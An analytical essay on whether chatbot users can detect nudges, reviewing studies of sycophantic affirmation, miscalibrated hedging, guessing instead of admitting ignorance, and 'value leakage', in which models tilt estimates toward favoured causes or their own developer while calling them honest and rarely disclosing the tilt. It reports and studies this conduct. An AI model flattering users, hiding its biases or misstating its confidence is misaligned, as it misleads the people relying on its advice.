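Stance works more like evidence. If the chatbot calls the patient's preference reasonable, he may count that as a second opinion, but its value depends on how readily the chatbot agrees with people. Suppose a frank adviser endorses a patient's preference 80% of the time when it is the better choice and 20% of the time when it is the worse one. A patient who was 50% sure of his preference can be 80% sure after an endorsement. If a chatbot endorses the better choice 90% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time, its endorsement should raise his confidence only to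 53%.

Both advisers might use exactly the same words. The patient can see the style of the reply and often that it agrees with him, but not whether it would have agreed as readily if he had leaned toward physiotherapy.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Nobody had told the models to agree, so this is evidence about trained behavior, though only in models from 2025 or earlier.

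The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero, while the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In a third set, made up of statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, the models affirmed the behavior 47% of the time.

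For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly took a side. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains why. Two trained annotators sorted replies into those that rejected the user's action, affirmed it openly, affirmed it implicitly or stayed neutral. They agreed on only 49% of replies, but on 84% when the choice was between rejection and open affirmation. If trained annotators can't reliably agree on whether a reply implicitly affirms the user's action, a user with a stake in the answer is unlikely to do better.

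### Affirmation changed judgments and warmth did not

The same team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. GPT-4o had sided with the writer in all four without being told to, and the researchers used these replies as the affirming ones. They then had GPT-4o write versions that found the writer in the wrong, and reword every reply in the tone of a close friend. Each participant read one reply, either affirming or disapproving and either neutral or warm.

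In the second experiment, participants saw only the neutral replies and were told that the reply came from either an AI or another person. In the third, participants spent eight rounds talking with GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The model had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how affirming replies, compared with disapproving ones, changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

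| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Warmth had no significant effect on either judgment, alone or in combination with affirmation, and neither did labeling the adviser as an AI or a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person and rated its advice as worse, but the advice swayed them about as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

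Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments that didn't vary the label, they were 13% more inclined to use the affirming AI again.

These experiments compare affirming replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral reply. Some of the difference could therefore come from disapproving replies making people more contrite than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition, but found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval.

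### Knowing that chatbots flatter

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". For example, a patient may recognize "I'm so glad you're finally doing this for yourself!" as flattery and still come away more sure about surgery.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants considered the affirming and non-affirming AIs equally objective. After using the AI, participants wrote a few sentences about their impressions, and 7% of those who had received affirmation described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the others. Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis, because people may have thought the AI objective, or biased, without mentioning it. Some people still called the AI objective when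 it had been instructed to take their side. In the second experiment, affirmation also had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective.

Neutral wording may help explain the impression of fairness. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the deception "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The reply takes the user's side, but it is worded like a counselor's report, with no praise or exclamation marks to put a reader on guard.

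### When people do recognize flattery

People can recognize sycophancy well in other people's conversations. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 291 people read a chat between a user and a model that the researchers had instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. On a five-point sycophancy scale, readers rated the flattering models 4.1 on average and the challenging ones 2.7. When the study was repeated with 295 new readers, the averages were 3.9 and 2.9. However, these readers had no stake in the conversation, and the researchers asked them directly about flattery and agreement in the questionnaire.

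Readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less, while those who saw more enthusiasm trusted it more. Readers also noticed when a chatbot agreed uncritically with everything the user said, but this had almost no relationship with trust in either group.

Recognition was much rarer in an experiment that used two chatbots with a similar manner. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students both chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. One had instructions to go along with the students' mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When an interviewer asked what differences they had noticed, only seven described anything related to agreement. Another five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve had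 noticed none.

Some students blamed themselves. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. The sample is small and each student used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes, so regular users might notice more. But these students used the two chatbots one after the other, so they could compare them more easily than most people can.

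Sun and Wang tested the combination of tone and agreement in an experiment where 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept a balanced view, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust, but it made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust. Praise apparently made people suspicious of the agreement that came with it. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same pattern, with affirmation raising participants' trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was also warm.

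If this is right, a developer who removes a chatbot's gushing tone but not its tendency to agree with users may make the agreement harder to detect. Flattery is annoying, but users can take it as a warning. Three students in Bo and colleagues' study said they already treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that an answer might be wrong.

Most of these experiments used chatbots that had been instructed to take a particular tone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides evidence that people can recognize a tone that comes from training. It draws on six months of discussion in a Reddit community about ChatGPT. Users spotted flattery from stock openings such as "Fantastic" or "Excellent". Detecting excessive agreement took more effort. Some users proposed business ideas they knew were bad, or pretended to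 be somebody else. Others put the same prompt to rival chatbots, or noticed that an answer reversed when they changed the question. People who haven't noticed sycophancy don't write posts about it, so the study can't show how common such detection is.

### Training a model to be warmer

Cheng and colleagues changed the wording of finished replies while keeping the content the same, whereas a developer changes the model that writes the replies. Their result therefore doesn't show that a developer can make a chatbot warmer without affecting people's judgment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effect of changing the model in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

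The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points across questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. This is worrying because a patient in long-term pain may express sadness when asking for medical advice.

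After the training, the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the original models or better.

The researchers intended to train only warmth, so the errors and extra agreement that came with it are unusually good evidence of how training can produce unintended behavior. The experiment also gives users some reason to be wary of warmth. But a neutral tone doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since GPT-4o used neutral language to defend people who were in the wrong.

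### Evidence that ordinary agreement does less harm

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that agreeable chatbots entrench people's views. Its 1,510 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary commercial ones, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

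The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up less committed to their initial leaning than people who decided alone. The difference between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the difference would grow. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated users' leanings less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

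Conlon and Schwardmann's results conflict less with Cheng and colleagues' than they first appear to. In both studies, more affirmation left people closer to the view they started with. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared affirmation with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. The decisions also differed. Someone dividing money between investments can learn something useful even from a chatbot that favors their existing view, but someone describing a quarrel mainly needs to consider the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues' affirming model mentioned in fewer than 10% of its replies.

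Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found limits to both the influence and the appeal of sycophancy. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, whose instructions ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing almost no matter what. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, though groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect. In this study and a second one on writing emails, people rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

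Users rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary model. In a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly disputed the chatbot's answers, the most sycophantic version was right only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. Users evidently noticed when a chatbot stopped affirming them, but their ratings don't show that they noticed when it affirmed them too much. The ratings also don't directly measure what users recognized. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an unfinished MIT project that varies flattery and shifts in the actual answer separately, and measures how well people recognize them.

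### Placing style and stance in the scheme

A chatbot's style is a transparent nudge. The patient can see from one reply that "you deserve some relief!" is encouraging, and can reasonably guess that the company wants its chatbot to be pleasant. The encouragement is a type 2 nudge if it affects how he weighs surgery against physiotherapy, and a type 1 nudge, like the airline's boarding music, if it only soothes him and keeps him chatting. He may misjudge how much it affects him, but the definition of transparency doesn't require him to know that.

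Stance is a non-transparent type 2 nudge when the patient is weighing his options and the chatbot supports whichever one he favors. From one reply, he can see that the chatbot agrees with him, but not that it agrees because of what he said. To find out, he has to make his own comparison, which is the second level of detectability. He can start a new conversation, give the same facts and say that he is leaning toward physiotherapy instead of surgery. If the chatbot now describes physiotherapy as just as reasonable as it described surgery, he can't use its agreement to judge which treatment is better.

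This test works best when the chatbot agrees openly. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. At that rate, a patient who favored surgery might read three points for it and two against, which looks balanced. If he asked again with the opposite leaning, the count might reverse, or chance might hide the difference. Reliably detecting such a slight bias would take an outside audit of many replies.

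## Can users see through hedging and confident wording?

Anyone who reads "physiotherapy may perhaps help" can see the hedge, but cannot tell whether the chatbot is less reliable on this claim than on others. If it is, the hedge is useful information. Hedges are calibrated when the confidence they convey matches how often such statements are right. A reader who relies less on a statement because of a calibrated hedge is responding to what Levy would call a reason.

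Hedging works as a nudge when the hedges are only weakly related to the model's chance of being right, or when one option gets a hedge and another, equally uncertain option doesn't.

### Miscalibrated and one-sided hedges

Suppose two chatbots each answer 200 questions and get 150 right. Each states 100 answers flatly and adds "probably" to the other 100.

| | Right when stated flatly | Right when hedged | Errors a user finds by checking only hedged answers |
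|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Second chatbot | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 25 of 50 |

The first chatbot's hedges help the user find its mistakes. With the second, checking the hedged answers would work no better than checking 100 answers at random. Both chatbots write "probably" equally often, so nobody could tell them apart just by reading their answers.

Researchers measure this difference with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first chatbot scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.50, which is the score for hedges placed at random.

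One-sided hedging can occur within a single reply. In the back-pain reply that leans toward surgery, surgery "helps" and physiotherapy "may perhaps help", although the trials are equally good. Surgery relieves pain in 80 of 100 patients and physiotherapy in 60, which would justify wording like "usually helps" and "often helps", but not a flat statement for one treatment and a double hedge for the other. The success rates give even less support to the reply that leans toward physiotherapy, because it hedges about surgery, the treatment that works more often.

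A chatbot can also be well calibrated on average and still hedge one-sidedly. It might hedge too much about physiotherapy and too little about something else, and the errors would cancel out over thousands of questions.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if it mostly affects wrong answers, so Poelitz and colleagues varied which answers they hedged.

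One study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person, who couldn't see the AI's choice, described a piece and GPT-4.1 picked one from 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants said what they would do after each of the AI's moves. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
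| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own estimates showed doubt | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

In the third group, the researchers hedged only the moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and these participants judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

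A real chatbot has no answer key, so for the fourth group the researchers placed hedges using the model's own estimate of how likely each piece was to be the right one. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be chance, while acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues didn't test the second drop for significance, and it is based on only 13 moves, but the result suggests that hedging can reduce acceptance of right answers at least as much as it reduces acceptance of wrong ones.

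Participants also rated how confident the AI sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. In the fourth group, the hedge lowered this rating from about 87 to about 35, whether the move was right or wrong. Participants noticed the hedges but had trouble telling which were justified.

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing the AI hedge elsewhere makes an answer without a hedge seem safer. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62% in the fourth group but fell from 51% to 37% in the third.

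### Confident wording and unnoticed mistakes

Confident wording can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral verdict on an illustrated scenario. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. The researchers also varied the tone: hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", while confident versions used "definitely" and "without doubt".

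When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of people who read a hedged explanation said yes, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. The wording did not significantly affect how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

These percentages probably include false alarms as well as caught mistakes. Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but also in 16% of the sound ones. The three percentages for wording average about 46%, which is too low unless they include the sound explanations. Hedges may therefore have prompted some false alarms. But confident wording had its largest effect on missing steps, the hardest errors to spot, so it probably did hide some real mistakes.

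Hedges greatly reduced acceptance in the puzzle but barely affected agreement here. A likely reason is that people already have opinions on moral questions, while the puzzle participants had little to go on except the AI's message. A patient who knows nothing about back surgery is more like the puzzle participants. In both experiments, the researchers added the hedges or confident words themselves, so the results don't measure how often chatbots use such wording.

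Long answers can have a similar effect without any confident words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, reported that people also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. A patient can see that a reply has three sentences on surgery and one on physiotherapy, but may not realize that the length alone makes the case for surgery seem stronger.

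### Do models hedge in the right places?

In 2025, many leading models did not reliably hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions with no instructions about hedging, so the results are evidence about trained behavior. They scored the confidence of each answer using human ratings of how confident various phrases sound. AUROC, which measures how well these scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.50 for GPT-5, no better than chance. It was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.76 for the smaller GPT-5-mini.

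One explanation is that models learn hedging as a style. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's expressed confidence may reflect such a style more than its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Poelitz and colleagues, also argue that training on human ratings can make models overconfident by penalizing expressions of uncertainty. More training can partly correct this. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on answers with hedges that matched how consistently it answered each question. On one set of questions, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

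A model might still use hedges in a consistent way of its own. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, for example, a regular user could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They asked each question repeatedly and treated a model as confident in a statement if its other answers rarely contradicted that statement. Then they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing each hedge.

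The average confidence levels for different hedges were close together, and they shifted between subjects. For GPT-5, the averages from one set of questions differed from its actual confidence by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on other sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers about history could therefore misread the word in its answers about medicine.

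Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without hedges, the similarity of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings across subjects fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 means an identical order. Users of such a model can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from whether it is "possibly" or "probably".

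Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, so their study doesn't show how the models hedge by default. It also measures whether a model's answers are consistent rather than whether they are true, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

Readers and models can also attach different meanings to the same word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled people's numerical interpretations of 115 expressions, such as "toss-up" at 50%. They found that models often use "possible" when they are much more certain than people would assume, though the models they describe, such as GPT-4o, are old. People also disagree with each other. Tao and colleagues note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence.

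### Likely outcomes and uncertain evidence

The hedge in "physiotherapy may perhaps help" could mean that the treatment fails many patients, or that nobody has studied it properly. A patient needs to know which, because they can rely on a 60% improvement rate from several large trials, but if that rate comes from one small trial, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can express both how likely an event is and how certain the prediction is. They gave nine models 100 estimates of an event's probability and had them choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood and one of seven for the certainty. If the estimates were all close to 80%, for example, the event was likely and the prediction fairly certain.

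On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for describing likelihood but only 0.37 for describing certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them summary statistics instead of the raw estimates didn't help. A different way of measuring uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's certainty score to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

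The models described numbers the researchers supplied, so the test doesn't measure how accurately models estimate their own reliability. It does suggest that even a model that describes success rates well may not warn a patient that those rates are based on limited evidence.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The plainest way for a chatbot to hedge is to say that it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, designed AA-Omniscience, a test that penalizes models for guessing at facts they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The results are evidence about models' trained behavior.

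Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists much lower rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Gemini 4 Argon (4%).

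A rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives about 88 answers, of which 80% are right. Another model knows only 50 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, of which 96% are right. The first model knows more, but users have more reason to check its answers.

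Users can't tell a wrong guess from a fact in a single answer, because the two may read exactly alike. When a model admits that it doesn't know, users can look elsewhere.

### What a reader can detect

Users can see a hedge in a single reply. They can also see one-sided hedging if they compare how the reply describes each option. None of these experiments measured how many people make that comparison, which would be worth knowing because caveats about competing books were the best predictor of a sale in the bookshop experiment.

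The patient can't tell from uneven hedges alone whether the evidence is uneven too. To check, the patient can start a new conversation, give the figures for both treatments under the names "treatment A" and "treatment B", add that the trials were equally good, and ask for a summary. If "may perhaps" disappears, the chatbot may have been reacting to the word "physiotherapy" rather than to the numbers. The patient should repeat the test a few times, since wording also varies by chance.

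Suppose a chatbot hedges about only one of two treatments that have equally strong evidence. Under Hansen and Jespersen's definition, this is a non-transparent type 2 nudge for a patient choosing between them, because the patient can't tell from the wording why the chatbot hedged about only one. If the definition didn't require the intention behind a nudge to be clear, the hedging would be transparent to a careful reader who knows that the evidence is equally strong.

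Miscalibration is non-transparent by either definition. Someone has to check many answers against the truth to detect it, because asking the same question again won't expose a chatbot that is consistently wrong. A user would need to check about 32 hedged answers and 32 unhedged ones to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the first invented chatbot from one whose hedges are unrelated to its accuracy. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time without a hedge and 70% with one, the user would need to check about 290 of each.

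Few users could check a model's hedges against enough known answers to detect miscalibration, even for trivia. Medical advice is harder to check, because the truth may take a year to emerge and a patient sees only his own result. The user would also need to check answers about medicine specifically, because the meaning of hedges shifts between subjects. The model might also change before the user had finished. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, and that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. Detecting miscalibration is therefore a job for outside auditors who have a large set of questions with known answers.

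Users can ask a chatbot to hedge whenever it is unsure, but they can't easily tell whether the request worked. When Tao and colleagues gave models that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82, while GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

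## Which influences show up only when many answers are compared?

A chatbot's tendency to list surgery first is a pattern across hundreds of replies, so a patient can detect it only by comparing replies. It is therefore non-transparent, whether or not the definition requires intention. Small tendencies take far more comparisons to detect than most people would guess.

### How much one reply can tell

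Suppose the evidence for surgery and physiotherapy is equally good, so a fair chatbot would list surgery first half the time, while a skewed one does so 70% of the time. The patient thinks he is equally likely to be using either chatbot. If he asks once and surgery comes first, the probability that his chatbot is skewed rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. If physiotherapy comes first, it falls to 37.5%. Even if the skewed chatbot always listed surgery first, one reply could raise the probability only to 67%, because a fair chatbot gives the same reply half the time.

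With more replies, the patient can count how often surgery comes first and check whether the count is too far from half to be chance. The number of replies he needs is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the chatbot's true rate of listing surgery first. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so that one fair chatbot in 20 would fail the test. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that one skewed chatbot in five would escape.

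| Surgery comes first in | Probability of a skew after one such reply | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of replies | 62% | 20 |
| 70% | 58% | 47 |
| 60% | 55% | 194 |
| 55% | 52% | 783 |

Halving the skew roughly quadruples the work.

The formula assumes the replies are independent and the chatbot's rate stays the same. The patient must therefore start a new conversation each time, switch off any memory of earlier chats, keep his wording identical and finish before the company updates the model. Before he looks at any replies, he must also decide what to count and how many to collect. Someone who checks 20 features of a fair chatbot at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

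The formula also works only if the fair rate is known. A fair chatbot would list each of two equally good options first half the time, but nobody knows how often it would write "you deserve some relief!" Without a known fair rate, the patient has to compare replies to two versions of his question, which takes longer. He needs about 93 replies to each version to tell a rate of 50% from a rate of 70%.

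### Value leakage

In *Value Leakage* (July 2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues used counterfactual comparisons to look for cases where a model's own values shape an answer that the user wanted to be neutral. They use "values" to mean general preferences, such as for morally good outcomes or for the company that made the model. They didn't instruct the models to favor anything, so their results are evidence about trained behavior.

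One task asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The researchers first asked each question many times and took the model's median estimate. They then told the model that the user had a bet with a friend, and that an estimate above the median would send a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. Another version swapped the causes. If the bet had no effect, half the estimates would favor the good cause. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. At those rates, a dozen replies would usually be enough to detect the larger bias, but detecting the smaller one would take about 300.

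The models differed in how openly they acknowledged the influence. In their reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming to help the good cause. The Claude models often wrote that they would give an honest estimate instead. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36 million, while repeatedly describing its figures as honest. The answers, which are all that many users read, mostly didn't mention the bet's influence.

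A second task is closer to ordinary use. The user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely acknowledged that its estimate had shifted. A model might reasonably read the question as being about the named company's prospects, so the researchers also tried a version in which the company appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic.

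In the third task, models scored 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, were asked to pick between two of them "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks followed its scores closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 0 means no relationship. Giving it a clock, whose digits could have served as random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time first and then decided what the digits meant. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. Models rarely disclosed that they favored an activity, and friends who got a hike instead of a nightclub would have no reason to doubt that the pick was random.

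Another task shows framing and selective emphasis. A user with an interesting job at one AI company and a duller, better-paid offer from another asks for research on whether interesting work matters most. A paper on how employees can reshape a dull job appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked there. Fable also described the paper in terms more favorable to leaving the current job when the offer was Anthropic's. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its replies about an Anthropic offer, while most other models did so in less than 1% of cases.

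Betley and colleagues can't say which individual replies were biased. Thirty-six million is a plausible number of giraffe spots, and the model might have given it without any bet. They estimate the biased share by treating the replies as a mixture, in which some follow the model's usual pattern and the rest always go the favored way. If a chatbot lists surgery first in 70% of replies instead of 50%, the biased share would be (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40%. Of every 70 replies with surgery first, 40 would come from the habit and 30 from the usual pattern. A patient who received one of these 70 replies couldn't tell which kind it was, even if he knew exactly what the habit was.

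Betley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks, particularly the bet, are artificial and that many of the biases are small. They also warn against using the tasks to rank models. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse, and a model that shows no bias toward its maker may simply lack that preference. The system prompt from Anthropic's Claude app often greatly reduced the bias in the donation task, so app users may see less of it than the researchers did.

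### Regenerating, reversing and swapping names

The easiest check for a user is to regenerate the reply. If the chatbot lists surgery first in one reply and second in the next, the patient can tell that the order means little. If surgery comes first every time, the order is probably systematic. But an answer may also stay the same because it is right, and regenerating doesn't show the patient what the chatbot would have told someone who asked differently.

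Reversing the question works best when the answer to one version logically determines the answer to the other. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The share of pairs with systematic contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, citing the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of each other. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find its argument convincing.

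Two replies can reveal a contradiction like this, but it takes more to show that the chatbot contradicts itself regularly. Advice is harder to test by reversing the question, because a cautious chatbot can reasonably tell a patient to see a doctor whether he asks about having surgery or about avoiding it.

An investor can repeat the AI-bubble task on a small scale by asking about the bubble once with Anthropic in the question and once with OpenAI, but the two estimates would probably differ a little even if the name had no influence. A patient user could detect large differences by asking each version many times. Detecting the gap between 15% and 50% in how often Claude Fable 5 cited the job paper would take about 27 replies to each version.

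The user also has to guess which detail matters, and it may be a surprising one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a programming question on which Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short function does in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this error to 1 reply in 30.

Omitting a name is often simpler than testing whether it influences the answer. An investor, for example, can leave out the company's name. Betley and colleagues had AI coding agents pick the best answers from a file that falsely labeled which model had written each one. The agents favored answers labeled with the names of stronger models. When instructed to load only the questions and answers, they no longer showed this preference.

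### Asking a second model

A model from another company may not share the first one's habits. If the two disagree, the user knows that at least one answer needs checking, but not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for opinions. Most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, and models from the same family were the most alike.

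*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Its conclusion that the three work like a single forecaster is too strong, because it measured each error against the same yes-or-no outcome, and two forecasters who independently guessed near 50% every time would also have highly correlated errors. Still, all three studies point in the same direction. If two chatbots both put surgery first, their agreement may come from a shared habit, in which case the patient has not received an independent second opinion.

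### Asking the model why

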